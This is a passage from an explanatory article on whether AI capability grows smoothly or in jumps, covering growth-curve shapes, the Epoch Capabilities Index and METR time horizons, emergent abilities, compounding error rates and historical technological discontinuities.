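# Explosive versus exponential progress in AI: sudden breakthroughs, their scope and their deployment

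## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and people who follow the field disagree about whether that progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones and release new versions every few months. Researchers compare the versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. On the smooth view, the results follow a steep but regular curve that planners can extend into the future. On the stepwise view, ability stays nearly level for a time and then jumps, so plans based on extending the curve fail when a jump comes.

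Lawrence K. Woods, a business executive, stated the stepwise view in *The non-linear reality of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Woods wrote that AI "produces quiet plateaus followed by discontinuities that shock incumbents". METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, stated the smooth view when it reported "a steady exponential increase" in its measurements of how long a task models can complete.

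The two statements are closer than they sound, because most of the figures Woods cites show smooth trends. They include power-law curves for the benefits of larger models, world computing capacity that doubles about every seven months, and METR's series, which Woods says doubles at a similar rate. A quantity with a constant doubling time has no plateaus. Only the article's remarks on "emergent" abilities, skills that appear in large models but not in small ones, support the idea of sudden leaps.

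### Four premises

The argument that sudden progress endangers safety planning has no single author. Its parts circulate separately, and people hold them in different combinations:

1. AI ability rises in steps.
2. A step improves more fields of work than people expected.
3. People put the new ability to use soon after it appears.
4. Safety plans that assume smooth growth therefore leave too little time to prepare.

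AI progress can be sudden or broad without being both. A new chess program that gained as much strength overnight as its predecessors gained in ten years would be a sudden advance, but only in one board game. If a general model improved by one percent a week in law, chemistry and bookkeeping, although its makers had aimed only at programming, the breadth of the improvement would surprise them, but the improvement would be gradual.

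Rapid use is a separate matter because it depends on people and institutions as much as on the model. A developer can keep a strong model to itself for half a year, and a hospital may need ten years to reorganise around it. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, can begin as soon as training ends, but diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, usually takes far longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, therefore separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement among AI forecasters to their having different ones of these three in mind.

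The claim about safety plans is a conclusion that also depends on how long safeguards take to build, which the other three claims do not cover. If a safeguard takes twelve months to build and ability doubles every four months, ability will have grown eightfold by the time the safeguard is ready, without a single leap. So planners can run out of time even if the stepwise view is false. If it is true, they can still have enough time, provided that they began work while models were far below the dangerous level. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. That argument depends on how soon the abilities arrive and would hold even if progress were smooth. Their separate request for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends does concern leaps.

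### Shapes of growth

Let $C(t)$ be some measure of ability at time $t$, counted in years. The table follows five imaginary technologies that all start at 1.

| Year | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Hyperbolic | Jump in year 3 | Trend break in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 | 32 | 16 |
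| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 5 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | no value | 128 | 256 |

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the yearly gain keeps getting larger. Its formula is $C(t)=C_0\,2^{t/d}$, where $C_0$ is the starting value and $d$ is the doubling time, here one year.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table uses one of many such formulas, $C(t)=2^{t(t+1)/2}$, which multiplies the value by 2 in the first year, by 4 in the second and by 8 in the third. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to four.

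Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case of faster-than-exponential growth. It follows $C(t)=A/(T-t)$ and approaches infinity at a definite date $T$. With $A=5$ and $T=5$, the doubling time is always half the time that remains, so it is two and a half years at the start and six months when one year is left. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to data must also expect something to interrupt the curve before $T$. Hyperbolic growth can also look unremarkable until late. In the table, the hyperbolic technology is the weakest of the five from year 1 to year 4, and it overtakes the plain exponential only about two months before $T$.

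A jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend. In the table, ability follows $C(t)=2^t$ before year 3 and $C(t)=4\times 2^t$ from then on. The growth rate is the same before and after the jump. The size of a jump can be measured in years of past progress, meaning the time the old trend would have needed for the same gain. If the jump multiplies ability by $F$ and the old trend multiplied it by $g$ each year, the size is $\log F/\log g$ years. A fourfold jump therefore equals two years of progress on a trend that doubles every year, but only eight months on one that doubles every four months.

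A trend break is a lasting change in slope, with or without a jump. The last column doubles every year up to year 2 and every six months after that, so $C(t)=4\times 4^{\,t-2}$ from year 2 on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows a trend break without a jump in OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict held-out code. The slope is about seven times steeper after February 2026. A break and a jump can also occur together. One of the candidate curves in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) consists of two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their line may start higher than the other, run steeper, or both.

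In the table, the jump and the trend break both reach 64 in year 4. Someone who expected 16 and sees only that figure cannot tell which occurred. A year later, the jump reaches 128 and the trend break 256. The difference matters a lot because a jump takes a fixed amount of time from planners, while a trend break takes more every year.

Surprise is a separate matter because it depends on what the forecaster expected. A forecaster who saw the exponential technology go from 1 to 2 and assumed equal yearly gains would predict 3, 4 and 5. The actual values are 4, 8 and 16, so the errors grow every year even though the growth rate is constant. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, suggests treating continuity as a measure of surprise. That is a useful shortcut, but it means the same curve can be continuous for one observer and discontinuous for another.

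### What "explosive" can mean

Writers on AI call growth "explosive" when it is very fast, when it accelerates itself, or when it is sudden, but these are different properties. A technology that doubles every month grows very fast, but its percentage growth rate stays constant and it makes no sudden jump. The hyperbolic technology in the table accelerates itself from the first day but grows slowly for years. The one with a jump improves suddenly, but grows at an ordinary rate before and after.

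"Intelligence explosion" refers to self-acceleration, in which AI improves AI and the growth rate rises. Discussions of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, often confuse speed with continuity. CeSIA treats these as separate questions and allows for a fast takeoff without jumps or a slow one with them, but notes that many people use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

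A loose definition can do as much damage as a loose word. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes that AI ability may grow superexponentially, and defines this by a positive third derivative. The first derivative of a quantity is its speed and the second its acceleration; the third, which Orban calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. The trouble is that an ordinary exponential also satisfies the condition. Each time one differentiates $C(t)=e^{kt}$, a factor $k$ comes out in front, so

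$$C'''(t)=k^3e^{kt},$$

which is positive at every moment for any growing exponential. A reader without calculus can check this on the exponential column of the table. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The increases in those gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the increases in the increases are 1, 2 and 4, all of them positive.

Even growth slower than exponential can pass a test for a positive third derivative. The curve $C(t)=t^3$ has a third derivative of 6, but its doublings take longer and longer. It multiplies by 8 between years 1 and 2, by about 3.4 the next year and by about 2.4 the year after.

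Orban concedes that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, and gives the right quantity to watch, the relative growth rate $\alpha(t)=C'(t)/C(t)$, along with the approximate doubling time $\ln 2/\alpha(t)$. But in the next paragraph he argues as though rising acceleration implied a rising growth rate. He also calls a positive third derivative necessary, which is wrong over a limited interval. For example, the third derivative of $C(t)=1+t^2$ is zero, yet its growth rate rises from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Orban tests his detection method only on simulated data and leaves the test on real AI data to others. If they used the third derivative as the sole criterion, they would find "superexponential" growth in every steady exponential trend, so it is safer to test whether the doubling time is shrinking.

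### One series on two scales

Much of the disagreement about leaps comes from how a chart's vertical axis is scaled. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 101 to 102. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200.

A technology that doubles every year for ten years grows from 1 to 1,024, and two accurate charts of that growth can look very different. On a linear axis ten centimetres tall, the curve rises about three millimetres in the first five years and five centimetres in the tenth year alone, so it looks like a long plateau followed by an explosion. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, it is a straight line that rises one centimetre every year.

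If the same technology also makes a fourfold jump in year 3, the logarithmic chart shows an extra step as tall as two years of ordinary growth. The linear chart, which must now stretch to 4,096, shows the jump as a bump of about half a millimetre. So the linear axis makes steady growth look sudden near the end and hides a true jump near the beginning. The best scale for finding jumps and trend breaks is the one on which the old trend was a straight line.

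Release dates also add small steps. A developer that releases one model a year will show progress in yearly steps even if its research advances every day, so the size of a single step is not evidence of a jump. Identifying a jump requires comparing the model with what the trend predicted for its release date.

### Two yardsticks

Two measures of AI ability dominate the debate, and they use different scales. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It addresses a defect of single benchmarks, which are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, and so cannot compare models several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched many tests together by way of the models that had taken more than one of them. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

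$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps every score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With $\alpha_b=1$, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A fitting program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks.

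The formula fixes neither a zero nor a unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predicted scores the same. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark, which placed OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2.65. The public index sets GPT-5 at 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a percentage growth rate of ECI is meaningless. Differences in ECI are meaningful within the model, because a given number of extra points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. The scale is therefore already logarithmic, so analysts read ECI on a linear axis.

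Anthropic computes its own version, which METR calls AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The other yardstick is METR's time horizon, which expresses ability in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, skilled professionals first attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where such times are missing, it relies on estimates. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six runs each. For every model METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success $p$ for a task that takes a person $t$ minutes:

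$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half, or $t=2^{\alpha/\beta}$. An imaginary model with $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=1$ has a horizon of 64 minutes. It would succeed on about 73% of tasks half that long and about 27% of tasks twice as long.

A model's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, according to a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026) by one of its main developers. Models usually finish far sooner than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software,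 machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. The 228-task suite gives unreliable readings above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Unlike ECI, the time horizon has a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour and a doubling time makes sense. Measured horizons run from seconds to many hours, so on a linear chart every model but the newest appears close to zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives the example of two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.5 and 4.6, between which the horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. On a linear axis, that increase exceeds all earlier progress in AI combined, while a logarithmic axis shows it as a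 little more than one doubling.

The two measures largely agree when the time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the time horizon ($R^2$ = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). Each extra unit on their original scale corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. Linear growth in ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and an upward bend in ECI corresponds to faster-than-exponential growth. The names of fitted curves can mislead, because when Epoch AI fits an "exponential" to the logarithm of the time horizon, the horizon in minutes grows as the exponential of an exponential.

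Neither scale guarantees that equal distances are equal gains in ability. Lewis points out that the spacing of ECI scores comes from the choice of the S-shaped curve, and that other curves could fit the benchmarks as well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's time-horizon data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improves only slightly within the easier range can appear to leap on METR's chart.

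## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden ability

A system can fail at a task for years and then start to succeed within months, even though its underlying skills improved steadily throughout. Several mechanisms can cause this. Some change what the system can do, while others change only how people score it or whether they find it worth using.

### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the system gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the result. If errors on different steps are independent, the system completes the task with probability

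$$P=p^n.$$

On a task of 100 steps, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% it succeeds in 90%.

The same formula gives the longest task on which the system still succeeds half the time. Setting $p^n=0.5$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln p=\ln 0.5$, so

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

This 50% horizon is about 69 steps at $p=0.99$ and 693 steps at $p=0.999$. When $p$ is near 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The error rate halves with each row of the following table.

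| Errors per 100 steps | Success on a 100-step task | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02% | 8 |
| 4 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 2 | 13% | 34 |
| 1 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 277 |

The time horizon grows exponentially, without a jump or a trend break. But success on the 100-step task stays near zero for a while, then rises from 2% to 61% in three halvings of the error rate. Compounding can therefore make a particular long task feasible quite suddenly, but the time horizon itself jumps only if the error rate falls suddenly.

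*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing. If the horizon starts at one step and keeps doubling, accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, even though the length of feasible tasks doubles each time.

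The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the system never repairs its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. This also happened with larger models, but not with reasoning models.

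Ord (2025) made a similar argument from METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, finding that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits the data about as well as METR's own curve. Each model would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot establish this decline either, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions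 shared.

So $p^n$ is a good way to explain why long tasks become feasible quickly, but a poor way to predict when they will. Error rates measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

The best-known evidence for sudden abilities comes from comparisons of small and large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities they called emergent, meaning that only the larger models had them, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and then their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion.

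*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that models answered 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The figures include no model between the last two sizes, which differ thirteenfold, so they cannot show how abrupt the change was. They also show improvement with model size rather than over time. A jump with size becomes a jump in time only if a developer moves to a much larger model in one release.

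Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way answers are scored creates most of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer of $L$ tokens earns credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly $p^L$, which is the compounding formula again. As $p$ improves smoothly, the score can stay near zero and then rise suddenly.

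The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance appeared to jump under all-or-nothing scoring, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the original scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the right answer. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing harsher scoring rules.

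Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer was already improving while the ordinary score remained near chance, but they could not tell from this at what size the score would start to rise. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, summarised the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues under a much bolder heading, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That conclusion does not follow from the reply, because a smooth curve for accuracy per token is useful for forecasting only if someone also knows how accurate a system must be to complete the task that matters.

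### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Du and colleagues on models of three sizes, in which jumps on two multiple-choice benchmarks persisted under the Brier score. By contrast, a study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues also report, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on the other six.

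Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for both results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size will therefore see a jump when the results switch from the failing group to the successful one, while one who averages over many runs will see a much smoother curve. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so they were not created by the scoring.

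In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using public snapshots saved throughout training. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then shot up between two snapshots. At the same time, several attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw on, learned the pattern the task requires. Copying the new attention patterns into the earlier snapshot recovered most of the missing performance. The timing varied from run to run, but larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably.

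This is good evidence that a narrow ability can appear abruptly in an individual model. It seems to happen when the ability depends on an internal pattern that helps little until most of it is in place. It is less clear whether such jumps matter for the strongest models, because the experiments used small models and nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. A large model presumably learns many such patterns at different times. If so, the jumps would mostly average out, and its overall performance would look smooth.

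These changes are harder to predict than to explain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance followed from a model's general skill at predicting text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 included some sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks on which results were noisy, showed no trend or got worse with scale. Prediction seems to work better when researchers control the conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in the amount of computation used for training. A developer who keeps the data and methods fixed may therefore be able to predict an ability that an outsider comparing different companies' models might miss.

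### Real tasks that give no partial credit

The objection by Schaeffer and colleagues is about measurement, and it is much weaker when the real task is itself all-or-nothing. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, a mathematical proof is invalid if one step is false, and a break-in that gets past nine of ten defences does not reach the data. In such cases the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and the sudden rise in success is real for anyone who relies on the system or has to defend against it.

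The objection still matters to forecasters, because smoother scores can reveal progress while the success rate is near zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones where possible and looking for internal signs of progress that precede the visible jump. Forecasters need to choose the smoother score carefully, though. Berti and colleagues point out that if the correct answer to a sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 differs by only one token but is wrong by 7,000.

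Many tasks are also more forgiving than they look. A lawyer can correct a flawed draft, and a programmer can run a program again after fixing an error. If success is easy to check, the system can simply try many times. With a success rate $q$ and $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, the system that gets 95% of steps right and completes a 100-step task in only 0.6% of attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. So a task whose results can be checked easily and reliably can become feasible while the single-attempt success rate is still very low. But real attempts are not independent. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence. If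 a model fails for the same reason every time, more attempts will not help much.

### A missing component

Sometimes a system already has most of what it needs for a task, and a single new method lets it succeed. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the main recent example. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version R1 completed more than 100. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training, because DeepSeek-V3 had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Part of the gain comes from writing out those steps, and part from training the model to do it well.

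A new component works only if the rest of the system is good enough. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters. Training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although other researchers soon made it work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. A method that looks useless on today's models may therefore produce a large gain on later ones, and better techniques can lower the size at which it starts to help.

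Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this dependence into a mathematical model. They treat the time horizon $h$ of an AI model released at date $d$ as a product:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big).$$

Here $b$ is base ability and $r$ is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. In the main version, $b$ and $r$ both follow S-shaped curves that rise quickly and then level off. If reasoning multiplies the horizon by four, it turns 20 minutes into 80 and one hour into four, so the stronger base model gains more minutes from the same method.

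Ge and colleagues then prove a theorem about a simpler model, the product of $k$ S-shaped curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. If $\alpha$ is the spacing, the relative growth rate of the product is

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used for benchmark scores. Each term is close to 1 well before a component's midpoint and close to 0 well after it. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have yet to level off. With three components it is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and finally 0.

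Growth in the theorem is exponential only at the start. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Steady exponential growth requires new components to keep arriving. The original formula allows for this, because a component that does not exist yet multiplies ability by 1. For example, if a new component arrived every two years and each eventually multiplied ability by ten, ability would double about every seven months in the long run. If new components stopped arriving, growth would end when the last one levelled off, unless AI systems could find new ones themselves.

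The shape of the growth also depends on how quickly developers exploit each component. If one release delivers the full tenfold gain, ability jumps every two years. If developers need two years to achieve the full gain, growth is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Separate breakthroughs can therefore produce a smooth trend, and a new breakthrough does not necessarily lift ability above that trend, since earlier ones helped to set it.

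The formula is a plausible way to think about progress, but there is little evidence for it. Ge and colleagues fitted it to 15 leading models and judged the fit on the same data, using more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential curve has. They acknowledge that the multiplication needs testing. Their forecast of a plateau assumes that no further component as important as reasoning will arrive, and data on past models cannot show whether one will.

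### Becoming good enough to use

People may suddenly start using an AI system even when its ability improves gradually, because they compare it with whatever they would use instead. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, and checking an AI system's attempt takes 20. If the attempt is wrong, the employee does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 30%, trying the AI first takes an average of $20+0.7\times60=62$ minutes, which is longer than doing the task without it. At 36%, the average is about 58 minutes. A sensible employee would therefore go from never using the system to always using it after an improvement of six percentage points, even though it saves less than two minutes per task.

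Something similar happened in language research. Wei and colleagues note that large general models overtook specialised ones on several benchmarks. For example, GPT-3 did so on the trivia test TriviaQA, and Google's PaLM on three tests of arithmetic reasoning. The general models had improved smoothly and predictably, but once they were ahead, researchers had a reason to stop building a separate model for each task, and the field began to move towards general-purpose systems.

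Use across a whole economy can change suddenly only if many people have nearly the same break-even point. That is unlikely, if only because people need different levels of reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. Ord calculated that, with a constant failure rate and a horizon that doubles every seven months, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability about one year after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after. The exact delays depend on the constant failure rate, a hypothesis Ord later abandoned, but a user who can tolerate frequent errors may still adopt a system years before one who cannot. Many abrupt individual decisions can therefore add up to a gradual change.

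### Jumps in ability and jumps in effect

Of these mechanisms, only a missing component and the abrupt learning of an internal pattern can produce a true jump in ability. Learning a pattern usually affects one narrow skill. A new component can improve many skills at once, so it is the most likely cause of a jump in a broad measure such as the ECI or the time horizon. Compounding and thresholds of usefulness produce sudden practical changes, such as a long task becoming feasible or a tool becoming worth using, while the underlying trend continues. Harsh scoring produces a jump only in the reported result, unless the real task penalizes errors just as harshly.

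The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. If a new training method cut a system's error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, its success rate on a 100-step task would rise from 37% to 90%. Its horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, would grow tenfold. On a trend that doubles every seven months, growth of that size would take nearly two years.

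## Past technologies and the older debate about jumps

The history of other technologies gives a starting estimate of how likely a jump in AI is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected that history in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). The study covers 38 trends in fields from shipbuilding to superconductors.

### How the study measured jumps

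The researchers measured how far each new record was ahead of the earlier trend, in years of progress at the past rate. In their example, a technology that gains two units a year stands at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

Progress in computer chess included a small jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play each other, and the best rating rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies one jump, in 2007, equal to a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate. A later study of the same ratings, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates it to 2008 and puts it at four years. The association moved some programs to faster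 computers at about the time a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead, so part of the rise came from hardware. Even in a series this regular, the size of a jump depends on how one extends the old trend and whether faster hardware counts as progress.

### How often jumps occurred

AI Impacts began with suspected jumps, which it found through its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. It then looked for a measure with enough historical data and counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one such jump and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. In total, 63 events caused 88 jumps, 39 of which were of a hundred years or more.

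Many of these jumps occurred in trends so patchy that a large departure means little. Only ten events clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
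| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest working temperature | 140 |

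These frequencies are upper bounds, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. Even so, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of a century or more. Some inventions considered revolutionary caused no jump on the measures the researchers checked. Penicillin, for instance, did not make US syphilis deaths fall abruptly below their earlier trend. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years, although the image series had only two years of earlier data.

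The ten-year minimum limits what the study can show about AI. If models' time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 145,000-fold in ten years. A jump equal to one year of progress would more than triple them and could ruin a safety plan, but it would fall below the study's minimum.

### What the jumps had in common

Jumps often came with a lasting change in speed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, planners who see a jump have reason to expect the growth rate to change too.

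Some past jumps came from thresholds like those that make long AI tasks suddenly feasible. The first Wright aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, the average speed of a record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft lacked the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Steady improvement in speed and range therefore produced one large jump in the record for crossing the ocean. Grace points out that people who followed rockets could likewise have predicted the later jump from missiles.

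Other jumps reflect demand more than technology. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its holds were never full and it lost money for years. The size of its jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13 when measured against a hyperbolic curve, which fits the growth of British warships better than a straight line or an exponential does.

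### Nuclear weapons and the choice of measure

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of curve. Over roughly a thousand years, the energy of explosives per unit of weight rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times that of TNT.

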